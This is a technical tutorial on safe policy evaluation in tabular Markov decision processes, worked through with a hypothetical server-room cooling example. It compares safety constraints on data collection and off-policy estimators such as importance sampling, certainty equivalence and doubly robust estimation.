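# Safe policy evaluation and data collection in tabular Markov decision processes

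## Why testing a new policy needs data and carries risk

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, a policy might set a fan's speed based on the temperature of a room, or choose which advertisement to show based on a search query. Policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy will perform, and people usually want that estimate before using the policy to control anything valuable. Making the estimate requires data, and the most useful data often come from acting differently from the current system, which can cause harm.

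*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that sets the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units in a server room. The team trained it entirely on historical operating records because they judged an accurate simulator too hard to build. The records were narrow, since conventional controllers had produced them, and any safety violation is unacceptable in a production data centre. So the team first compared methods on a small physical testbed they built with 22 servers and one cooling unit, then ran experiments totalling 2,000 hours in a commercial facility. They report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no breach of the safety or operational limits. These results are encouraging, but the team had them only after running the experiments.

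In general, the surest way to learn whether a policy is safe to run is to run it, which risks harm if the policy is unsafe. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the cost and danger of executing a bad policy as the reason industry wants to evaluate policies without executing them. A simulator helps, and Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a team that chose one because a policy learned online might breach service requirements or let equipment overheat. But simulators have errors of their own, so someone must eventually collect real data. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, point out that a simulator's transitions often differ from the real system's, so a testing plan tuned in simulation may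 work badly outside it.

### A model small enough to compute by hand

A tabular Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with finitely many states and actions. At each step the system is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the system yields a random reward and moves to a random next state. "Markov" means that the odds of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. "Tabular" means that one can write the whole model down with a row for each state and action. An episode is one run of the system from its starting state, and the horizon L is the number of steps in it. Each step also carries a cost, a number measuring harm, for which lower is better. (Some papers use a safety value instead, for which higher is better.)

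A hypothetical server room has two states, and the reward is energy saved. When the room is warm, the building's controls force the fan to high, so that state has only one action.

| State | Action | Average reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | High fan | 1 | 1 | Cool |
| Cool | Low fan | 3 | 1 | Cool or warm, probability 1/2 each |
| Warm | High fan | 0 | 5 | Cool |

Every episode starts cool and lasts two steps. The value of a policy is the expected total reward of an episode. A policy that always runs the fan high has value 1 + 1 = 2 and expected cost 1 + 1 = 2.

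A new policy tosses a fair coin between high and low fan whenever the room is cool. We find its value by working backwards. At the last step, the expected reward is ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 in a cool room and 0 in a warm room. At the first step, high fan earns 1 now and 2 later, for a total of 3. Low fan earns 3 now and an expected ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 later, for a total of 4. The policy chooses each with equal probability, so its value is 3.5. The same calculation for cost gives 2 after high fan and 4 after low fan, so the expected cost is 3, which means the new policy saves more energy than the old one but also does more harm.

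The same number can also be computed from occupancies, which will matter later. The occupancy of a state and action is the probability that the policy visits that state and takes that action. Because a state can recur within an episode here, occupancies are computed separately for each step. At the second step, the new policy is in the warm state with probability 1/4, in the cool state choosing high with probability 3/8, and in the cool state choosing low with probability 3/8. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives 0 + 3/8 + 9/8 = 1.5. The first step contributes 2, so the total is again 3.5. Occupancies show how much each row of the table affects the answer.

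All this was easy because the table was complete. An engineer testing a new policy is missing some of the entries. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024), which studies this problem, assumes that the engineer knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or the safety values. The one exception is the total safety value of the policy already in use, which is known. In other versions of the problem, the transition probabilities are unknown too.

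### Three policies and three sources of data

Mukherjee and colleagues motivate their problem with web marketing. A company has learned a new policy from old data but has never run it on a real user. It would like the new policy to be at least as good as the one already live. Engineers test the new policy on some users before deploying it to all of them.

That example involves three policies. The target policy π is the one whose value the company wants to know. The baseline policy π0 is the one already in use, which everyone accepts as safe. The behaviour policy b is the one that runs while the company collects data. It can be the target, the baseline or another policy, and most of the subject is about choosing it well.

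The on-policy method runs the target policy itself and averages the total rewards. The average converges on the true value without any correction or model, provided that test conditions resemble the conditions of use. However, the method takes time and exposes the system to a policy nobody has checked. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller on the chiller plants of two facilities, one of them on a university campus. Each step lasted five minutes, so a day produced about 300 samples. At that rate, a million steps would take nine and a half years. Because weather and building load also affect energy use, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing one, discarded data from the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar temperature and load.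 Each test took three months. The learned controller saved about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other, but the team could not determine which of its design choices had helped, because testing each variant would have taken too long.

Advertising has the same problem, despite having far more traffic. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing. A controlled experiment there typically takes a couple of months and requires a complete implementation of the change being tested, and all experiments must share the same limited pool of users.

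**Reusing old logs.** Logs from an existing policy are easy to collect, and reading them harms nobody, but they cover only the states that policy visited and the actions it took there. In the server room above, a baseline that always runs the fan high never enters the warm state and never tries low fan, so its logs would fill only one of the table's three rows, however long it ran. Luo and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Their existing controller followed fixed rules, and many of its settings never varied in the data. Models trained on those data often predicted energy use from the state alone, so they were useless for choosing between actions even though their prediction error looked fine.

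Logs can also mislead when they omit something that influenced the decisions. Bottou and colleagues compared Bing pages where the system had predicted a high chance of a click on the top advertisement with pages where it had predicted a low one. Users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5 per cent of the pages with the high prediction and 6.2 per cent of those with the low one, so a strong top advertisement seemed to help the second. The pattern reversed when the researchers also split the pages by the predicted click chance of the second advertisement. Where that chance was low, users clicked the second advertisement on 4.8 per cent of pages with a strong top advertisement and 5.1 per cent of pages with a weak one. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6 and 18.1 per cent. The likely cause is the user's intention, since people who want to buy something click more on everything. In an MDP,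 intention would be part of the state, but the log left it out. Estimates based on the wrong states can look precise and still be wrong, however much data the log contains.

**Designing a behaviour policy.** One can choose the behaviour policy b so that its data are as informative as possible about the target policy π. The estimator then corrects for the difference between the two policies. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025), one of several works on this idea, shows that well-designed behaviour policies provably reduce the variance of return estimates. Running b can measure π better than running π itself, because π may spend most of its time where there is little left to learn.

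But informative states can also be dangerous. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on a simulated grid with 1,000 states. An earlier method, which designs its behaviour policy for low variance and ignores safety, incurred about 1.6 times the cost per episode of running the target policy. They worry that in practice such a policy might overheat a data centre, and cite Google's as the example. That concern does not depend on the Google example, which is common in the field but poorly supported. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) records criticism that the widely cited 40 per cent saving lacks peer review and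 reproducibility.

### The problem in one line

Suppose there is time for K episodes of L steps each, which makes n = KL samples. Before episode k, the data collector chooses a behaviour policy $b^k$, possibly using everything seen so far. At the end it has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and computes from it an estimate $Y_n$ of the target's value $V^\pi$. The task is:

$$\min_{b^1,\dots,b^K}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Y_n - V^\pi)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to a safety constraint on } b^1,\dots,b^k \text{ for every } k \le K.$$

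The aim is to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) of the estimate. The mean is taken over all the datasets the same procedure could produce, because repeating the experiment would give different rewards and a different estimate. MSE equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, so an estimator that is right on average can still have a large MSE if its estimates vary widely. The safety constraint can take several forms. Mukherjee and colleagues require theirs to hold for every k, so that a collector cannot do damage early and make up for it by the end.

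The server room example shows how the need for data and the risk of collecting it affect each other. Suppose the engineer knows everything in the table except the average reward in the warm state, where individual rewards have variance 16. The target policy reaches the warm state in a quarter of its episodes, so any error in that average changes the estimate of $V^\pi$ by a quarter as much. With N observations of the warm state, the MSE is therefore (1/4)² × 16/N = 1/N. We can compare 100 episodes (n = 200 samples) each of the baseline, the target, and a behaviour policy that picks low fan three times in four when the room is cool.

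| Policy run | Expected visits to the warm state | Expected total cost | Approximate MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 200 | No estimate possible |
| Target | 25 | 300 | 0.040 |
| Behaviour | 37.5 | 350 | 0.027 |

The behaviour policy does more harm per episode than the target policy, but it can do less in total if the engineer stops the test once the estimate is accurate enough. It reaches an MSE of 0.040 in about 67 episodes, at a total cost of about 233, against 300 for the target policy. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where a method with 1.6 times the on-policy method's cost per episode reached the same accuracy at a total cost of 880 instead of 1,000. Whether such a policy counts as safe therefore depends on whether the safety limit applies to the total harm over a test or to the harm in each episode.

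### Accuracy as a promise

MSE is convenient for theory, but someone deciding whether to deploy a policy usually wants to know that the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerable error and δ bounds the chance of exceeding it. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most MSE/ε². In the server room the target beats the baseline by 1.5, so an error of ε = 0.5 would not change which one looks better. For this ε, the 100 target episodes give δ = 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, and the 100 behaviour episodes give about 0.11. These are crude upper bounds, and the real failure rates may be much lower. Small values of δ matter most when errors are rare and large, and an average over datasets can hide such errors.

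### How this differs from looking for a good policy

Most of reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value, and such a search can succeed without accurately estimating the value of a given target policy. Suppose the average reward in the warm state is an unknown x, and ignore cost. Starting with low fan and continuing with it if the room stays cool earns 3 + ½·3 + ½·x. Starting with high fan and then switching to low earns 1 + 3 = 4, so low fan is the better start whenever x is above −1. Once the data make it clear that x is above −1, the search needs no further measurements of x. Evaluation still does, because each unit of error in x shifts the estimate of the target's value by a quarter of a unit. Evaluation therefore requires continued sampling of any action that the target takes and whose reward is still uncertain, even if a search could abandon that action because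 it looks bad.

The safety constraint also differs. In a constrained MDP, the usual framework for safe reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the highest-value policy whose expected cost stays under a limit. Many methods enforce this limit only on the final policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, gives a similar guarantee for performance. The user chooses a minimum performance and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't cover what happened to the users, patients or servers that supplied the data.

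If the server room has a cost limit of 3 per episode, the target policy meets it exactly and could pass a check on the deployed policy. But the behaviour policy used to test it has an expected cost of 3.5, which exceeds the limit for as long as the test lasts. Running the target policy instead is not safe in general, because its cost is unknown before the test. Data collection that must be safe from the first episode has to rely on existing information, which is often only the record of the baseline policy.

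## Choosing the safety requirement for data collection

A safety requirement for data collection needs a standard for judging harm. An engineer could compare the harm from data collection with that of the baseline policy, whose harm everyone already accepts, or with that of the target policy. The engineer could also set a fixed limit on harm or list events that must never happen. These requirements permit very different ways of collecting data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes treating safety as a single concept as a common mistake and advises designers to decide which kind they need before they choose an algorithm.

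### A floor relative to the baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website. It cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point, because it needs the cash to operate. They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state. In each round the company picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. The default arm is the current website, with average reward $\mu_0$. If the arm chosen in round s has average reward $\mu_{I_s}$, the company requires

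$$\mu_{I_1}+\mu_{I_2}+\dots+\mu_{I_t} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0 \quad \text{in every round } t,$$

with α = 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the budget. Each round on the default arm adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and any arm worth less than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ uses some of it up.

The obvious way to satisfy this requirement is to play the default arm until the budget covers the worst loss an ordinary learning algorithm could cause, then run that algorithm. Wu and colleagues' method instead checks the budget every round. It plays the arm an ordinary learner would try next if a pessimistic estimate of the resulting budget is not negative, and otherwise plays the default arm. The first method multiplies the reward lost during learning by a factor that grows as α shrinks, whereas checking every round only adds a separate amount to the loss.

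Extending this to several states is harder, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. A harmless action can lead to a state where even the baseline does badly, so going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. For their safety requirement, they add up the expected rewards of the policies that actually ran. When every episode starts from the same state, this is the sum of those policies' values, and an episode of the baseline always adds to the budget. Nobody can guarantee a floor on the rewards actually received, because even the best policy will sometimes miss it through bad luck. Averaging over every way the learning process might have gone would remove the luck, but the learner sees only one run and cannot estimate that average.

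Mukherjee and colleagues use this condition for policy evaluation, with a separate safety value in place of the reward. Writing $V_{\text{safe}}^{b}$ for the expected safety value of an episode under policy b, the cumulative floor is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_{\text{safe}}^{b^j} \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0} \quad \text{for every } k \le K.$$

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the baseline's safety value is known, but *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) drops a similar assumption and estimates the baseline's reward from the data as they arrive.

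Some versions of the floor are weaker. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a method that must satisfy the floor only at set checkpoints, and its budget can go negative in between. That might suit a company that answers to its investors once a quarter. But checking constantly may cost little. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound on lost reward that applies even when the floor matters only at the end, and their method, which respects it throughout, comes close to that bound. (Their result concerns lost reward, not the accuracy of an evaluation.)

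A stricter version applies the floor to each episode separately. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require every policy that runs to have an expected reward no more than a fixed amount below the baseline's. The collector can no longer use good performance in early episodes to make up for a worse policy later. They argue that this is more practical because an episode is often a complete task, such as a robot's walk from one point to another, and a total over many walks cannot capture damage during one of them.

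### A limit relative to the target

Chen and colleagues compare the behaviour policy with the target policy instead. Let $V_{\text{cost}}^{b}(s)$ be the expected cost from state s to the end of the episode. The target-relative limit is

$$V_{\text{cost}}^{b}(s) \ \le\ (1+\kappa)\,V_{\text{cost}}^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The target policy always satisfies this requirement, so at least one policy is always allowed. With κ = 0, the expected cost of collecting the data is no higher than that of running the target. In the server room of the previous section, the behaviour policy that picks low fan three times in four has an expected cost of 3.5, against 3 for the target, so it is allowed only if κ is at least 1/6. At κ = 0, the behaviour policy cannot start with low fan more than half the time, so it cannot visit the warm state more often than the target does.

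This limit is too loose when the target policy is unsafe. If the target would damage equipment in half its episodes, the behaviour policy may do so too. The limit can also be too strict. Where the target's expected cost is zero, (1+κ) times that cost is also zero, so the behaviour policy can take no risk, however large κ is. The engineer also has to estimate the limit from past data, because nobody has run the target yet.

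### A fixed ceiling

The constrained MDP adds a cost and a limit d to the ordinary model. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Applied to data collection, it gives

$$V_{\text{cost}}^{b^k} \ \le\ d \quad \text{for every } k \le K.$$

This form is popular partly because costs add up over an episode as rewards do. One can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, solve the result as an ordinary MDP, and adjust the multiple until the policy keeps the cost within the ceiling.

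Chen and colleagues object that a fixed ceiling may be infeasible. In the server room, the lowest cost any policy can achieve is 2 per episode, so a ceiling of 1.5 rules out every policy. A ceiling of 2 is feasible but useless, because the collector can never start with low fan and so never measures the reward in the warm state.

Methods that put a ceiling on expected cumulative cost often enforce it only on the final policy. Of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for learning by interaction under such a ceiling, very few guarantee it during training. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that a baseline floor, by contrast, constrains the learning algorithm itself.

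### A ban

The last form is a list F of state–action pairs that must never occur:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{b^k}\big[(s_t,a_t)\in F \text{ for some } t\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \le K.$$

A ban prevents only the harms that its list covers. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) points out that labelling single states unsafe misses harm that builds up over a sequence, such as a vehicle's average speed exceeding a limit over some stretch. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out, where the whole route can be dangerous even though no single stretch of road is.

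Wachi and colleagues describe a way round this. The collector starts each episode with an allowance, subtracts each step's cost from it, and may not take any step that costs more than what remains. As long as costs are never negative, this is equivalent to keeping the total cost within the allowance. For example, suppose the server room has an allowance of 5 per episode. Starting with low fan costs 1 and leaves 4, but if the room then warms up, the next step costs 5, which is more than what remains. The collector therefore has to rule out low fan at the start, even though its immediate cost is only 1. This method needs a bigger table, because each state must have a separate row for every possible remaining allowance.

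Bans can also forbid too much. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example where a hard ban blocks an action that the best policy within a cost limit needs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that strict constraints can be infeasible or excessively conservative when the system is uncertain, while bounds on expected cost do not provide a strict guarantee. In evaluation, a ban prevents collecting data on forbidden actions that the target policy takes, though a target policy that takes them has presumably already failed.

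### Converting between cost and safety value

Comparing the floor with the other limits requires converting between safety value and cost. Mukherjee and colleagues sometimes call their safety value a "cost", and taking that term literally would reverse the inequality.

Simply changing the sign doesn't work. The server room's baseline costs 2 per episode, which would become a safety value of −2. With α = 0.1 the floor would be 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, and the baseline itself would break it. The usual fix is to subtract the cost from a constant m at each step, with m large enough to keep the baseline's safety value positive. For an episode of L steps, $V_{\text{safe}} = mL - V_{\text{cost}}$, and the cumulative floor becomes a limit on average cost:

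$$\text{average cost per episode} \ \le\ V_{\text{cost}}^{\pi_0} + \alpha\,V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}.$$

The choice of m changes what α means. With m = 6, the baseline's safety value is 12 − 2 = 10, and α = 0.1 permits an average cost of 3. With m = 11, the safety value is 22 − 2 = 20, and the same α permits an average cost of 4. Readers therefore need to know where zero is to interpret a tolerance of 10 per cent. Revenue has a natural zero, but many measures of harm don't, and for those it is better to choose the permitted extra cost first and calculate α from it.

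### One plan under every requirement

Suppose the baseline's safety value is 10 per episode and α = 0.1. An engineer plans 100 episodes, using the baseline in 90 and a policy with a safety value of 0 in the other 10. An episode's shortfall is 10 minus its safety value.

| Requirement | Bad episodes last | Bad episodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative floor | Met, with nothing to spare | Broken in episode 1 |
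| Floor of 9 in each episode | Broken in episode 91 | Broken in episode 1 |
| Target-relative limit, target equally harmful | Met | Met |
| Fixed ceiling of 1 per episode | Broken in episode 91 | Broken in episode 1 |
| Ban | Depends on the list | Depends on the list |

Under the cumulative floor, each baseline episode adds 1 to the budget and each bad episode subtracts 9. If the bad episodes come last, the plan has collected 900 after 90 episodes, 90 more than the required 810. That surplus exactly covers the ten bad episodes, so the plan finishes with the required 900. If the bad episodes come first, the budget falls to −90 and returns to zero only at the end. The order matters to a company that could run out of cash, but if each bad episode injures one person, ten people are injured in either order.

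The target-relative limit permits the plan in either order, and would also permit 100 bad episodes. The fixed ceiling of 1 is the same rule as the per-episode floor of 9, and a ceiling of 10 would allow anything in this example. The ban depends on what the zeros represent, not on these numbers. The plan probably passes if they mean that customers bought nothing, but it should not pass if they mean that someone put a hand in a machine.

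The engineer can also get around the per-episode limits by choosing the bad policy with probability 1/10 at the start of each episode, instead of scheduling ten bad episodes. Every episode then has an expected safety value of 9, so the plan satisfies the cumulative floor, the per-episode floor and the ceiling. It still produces ten bad episodes on average, and the first episode has a 1 in 10 chance of being bad. So a floor on expected reward, even one that covers every episode, does not guarantee that the robot will be safe on any particular walk. Li and colleagues' algorithms similarly meet their floor by mixing the baseline with riskier policies.

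### Expected harm and the chance of harm

Papers often promise safety "with high probability", and the phrase has two meanings. Li and colleagues require

$$\Pr\big[V^{b^k} \ge \gamma \ \text{ for all } k \le K\big] \ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where γ is the floor. The quantity inside the brackets is already an expected value. The probability is there because the collector doesn't know the model and may misjudge which policies clear the floor, so δ is the risk of such a misjudgement, not the risk of an accident. The coin-tossing plan above clears a floor of 9 with no misjudgement at all, yet over 100 episodes it is almost certain to produce at least one zero.

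A chance constraint limits accidents by requiring the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode to be at most some small p. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), a study of controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, shows that a ceiling on expected cost can enforce this constraint. Each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost over the episode must be at most p. This total is the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is at least as large as the probability of one or more visits, so that probability is also at most p.

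A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the ceiling on expected unsafe steps. Suppose a policy enters an unsafe state in 1 per cent of episodes and then stays there for ten steps. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, so a ceiling of 0.05 rules it out, although its chance of a violation is only 0.01. The ceiling is therefore a cautious substitute for the chance constraint and may rule out useful tests. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that its probability constraint has no equivalent form as a sum or an average.

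Chance constraints usually cover one episode, but a test has many. If each episode independently has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 100 episodes is 63 per cent. To keep the risk for all 100 episodes below 5 per cent, the engineer needs to keep the risk in each episode to about 0.05 per cent.

A floor on the rewards actually received can be guaranteed in special cases, though Garcelon and colleagues found this impossible in general. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) guarantees such a floor when the default action gives a known, constant reward. Suppose the default earns a company exactly 10 per round and the company tolerates a 10 per cent shortfall. After nine default rounds it has 90, so it can try another action in the tenth and stay within its tolerance even if that action earns nothing. It could not be certain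 of this if the default's rewards varied.

### Matching the requirement to the harm

The cumulative floor suits lost revenue, because money earned in one episode makes up for money lost in another. Wear on a machine also adds up, but the machine's physical limit doesn't depend on how hard the old policy drove it, so a fixed ceiling fits better. If one episode can do damage by itself, there should be a ceiling for each episode as well as for the whole test.

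A ban is appropriate for injuries, since no number of good episodes compensates for one. Where zero risk is unattainable, a chance constraint can cover the whole test instead. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. In data collection, the added safety makes the estimate less accurate. The target-relative limit suits a narrower case, where people have already agreed to run the target as a test and only need to decide whether a cleverer test would do more harm. An engineer can also combine requirements, such as a ban on temperatures that destroy servers and a cumulative floor for everything else.

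The simplest way to set α is to start from the total loss the organisation can bear. Over K episodes the floor permits a loss of $\alpha K V_{\text{safe}}^{\pi_0}$, so a company that can bear a loss of 100 over 100 episodes worth 10 each would set α = 0.1. α also determines how soon the collector can try a risky policy. Before the first episode with a safety value of zero, the collector must run (1−α)/α baseline episodes, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

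For a one-state problem with no prior data, *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) requires the behaviour policy to be worth at least (1−α) times the baseline for all average rewards between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy must therefore keep at least (1−α) of the baseline's probability on every action. If it gave some action less, it would violate the requirement when only that action had a nonzero average reward. For example, if the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, then α = 0.1 reserves 0.36, 0.09 and 0.45 of the traffic for those actions and leaves 0.1 to reassign. Past data loosen this restriction by ruling out some of the possible rewards.

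The engineer should also work out how α affects accuracy. In the server room, where only the warm state's average reward is unknown, suppose m = 6, which makes the baseline's safety value 10. Over 100 episodes, the floor permits 1,000α of extra cost. Each visit to the warm state adds 4 more to the cost than a step in the cool state, so the floor allows 250α visits and the MSE is about 1/(250α). The MSE is then 0.04 for α = 0.1 and 0.08 for α = 0.05. Halving α doubles the MSE unless the test runs for twice as many episodes.

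A κ of zero is a sensible starting point, because the test then does no more expected harm than running the target. Before raising κ, the engineer should convert the limit into an absolute cost and compare it with the baseline's. In the server room, κ = 0.1 permits an expected cost of 3.3 per episode, 65 per cent more than the baseline's 2. Most of that increase comes from the target, whose expected cost is already 3. If nobody has approved that much harm, the engineer should add a fixed ceiling alongside the target-relative limit.

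## Choosing an estimator and working out how many episodes it needs

The safety requirement limits the harm done during a test. A more accurate estimator needs fewer episodes, so switching to one reduces the total harm even if the data-collecting policy stays the same.

### Five estimators

Plain Monte Carlo is the on-policy method described earlier, which averages the total rewards from K episodes of the target policy:

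$$Y^{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t^k,$$

where $r_t^k$ is the reward at step t of episode k. The estimate is unbiased and needs no record of the states. Its MSE is the variance of one episode's total reward, divided by K.

Importance sampling corrects data from a behaviour policy b by weighting each episode. The weight is a product of ratios $\rho_t = \pi(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)$, one for each step:

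$$Y^{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t^k\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t^k.$$

In the server room, when the room is cool, the target policy π chooses low fan half the time and the behaviour policy b chooses it three times in four. Each choice of high fan in a cool room has a ratio of 2, and each choice of low fan has a ratio of 2/3. An episode with two high-fan choices in a cool room gets a weight of 4, and one with two low-fan choices gets a weight of 4/9. The estimate is unbiased if b sometimes takes every action that π might take. The engineer needs complete episodes and must know b's probability of choosing each action it took.

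Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Each reward's weight includes only the ratios up to that step:

$$Y^{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\rho_{1:t}^k\, r_t^k, \qquad \rho_{1:t}=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t.$$

It has the same data requirements, is also unbiased, and usually has lower variance. Another variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the average weight in the data. This reduces the variance further but adds a bias, which disappears as the data grow.

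Certainty equivalence uses the data to fill in the table. The engineer estimates each row's average reward $\hat r_t(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $\hat P_t(s'|s,a)$ from the observed averages and frequencies, then works backwards from the last step:

$$\hat V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\hat r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P_t(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The estimate is $\hat V_1$ at the starting state. This method is also called the "direct method" or the "plug-in estimator". It doesn't need b's action probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that such a model can be built from fragments of episodes. The method's bias comes from rows with too little data. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2022) show in *ReVar* that if the transition probabilities are known, the bias is zero once the data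 contain every state–action pair that the target uses.

The doubly robust estimator combines a model with importance weights. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from one-step problems to sequences. Let $\hat Q_t(s,a)$ be the model's estimate of the reward from step t onwards after taking action a in state s. For each episode, start with $D_{L+1}=0$ and work backwards:

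$$D_t = \hat V_t(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over the episodes. The model supplies a first guess, and the weights apply only to the difference between that guess and what happened. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is bad, as long as the action probabilities are right and the model comes from separate data. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the episodes in half, fit a model on each half, use each model in the estimate from the other half, and average the two estimates.

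The doubly robust estimator was tested on the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car must climb a hill, using 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. With a suitable split of the data between fitting and evaluation, it was more accurate for all four target policies than ordinary or weighted importance sampling, even though those methods used all the data for evaluation. In a simulation of a charity's appeals to donors, where the model had nearly exact transitions but inaccurate rewards, a variant of the doubly robust estimator did better than both weighted importance sampling and the model alone.

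### Why importance sampling fails over long horizons

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a single state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses each action with equal probability, and the target policy always takes the first. An episode of $L$ steps has weight $2^L$ if the behaviour policy takes the first action at every step, which has probability $2^{-L}$, and weight zero otherwise. At $L = 10$, on average one episode in 1,024 has nonzero weight. With 1,000 episodes, there is a 38 per cent chance that none matches the target policy, and the estimate is then zero whatever the rewards were.

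Suppose that each reward for the first action has mean 1 and variance 1, so the target's value over ten steps is 10.

| Estimator | MSE with 1,000 episodes | Growth with L |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 112.5 | $L^2\,2^L$ |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 8.0 | $2^L$ |
| Doubly robust, with an exact model | 2.0 | $2^L$ |
| Certainty equivalence | 0.02 | $L$ |

Importance sampling has a standard error of about 10.6 here, which is larger than the value it estimates. The doubly robust estimator also has a large error, even with an exact model, because it still multiplies the random part of each reward by the importance weight.

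The sample variance may not show how large the true variance is. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the variance of the weight rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. When it was estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, because the episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the variance calculations often exceeded the largest number the computer could represent.

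Importance sampling still works if the two policies are similar. If no ratio exceeds 1 + 1/L, the weight of an episode cannot exceed e, or about 2.7, however long the episode is. But only target policies that barely differ from the behaviour policy meet this condition.

### When paths share states

Certainty equivalence works in this example because every episode passes through the same state. About 500 of the 1,000 episodes take the first action at any given step, and each of them provides information about that action's reward, whatever happened earlier in the episode. Importance sampling discards this information. As Jiang and Xie put it, the method treats the problem as a tree of ever-branching trajectories and needs data on the target policy's whole path.

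Some problems are tree MDPs, in which each state after the start can be reached from only one earlier state and by only one action. If the state in the example records every action so far, there are 512 possible states at step 10. The target policy always reaches the same one, but the behaviour policy reaches it and takes the first action there in only one episode in 1,024. Certainty equivalence now has the same large-sample variance as the doubly robust estimator with an exact model, 2,046 divided by K. Jiang and Li proved that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance in a tree MDP without extra knowledge.

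The engineer's assumptions partly determine whether a problem is a tree or a layered MDP, where different paths can lead to the same state. Jiang and Li represent each state in their tree by its entire history so that they need no Markov assumption. An engineer who believes that only the current temperature matters can combine all the histories that lead to a cool room into one state. Evaluation then needs far fewer episodes, but if heat stored in the walls also matters, certainty equivalence may converge to the wrong value.

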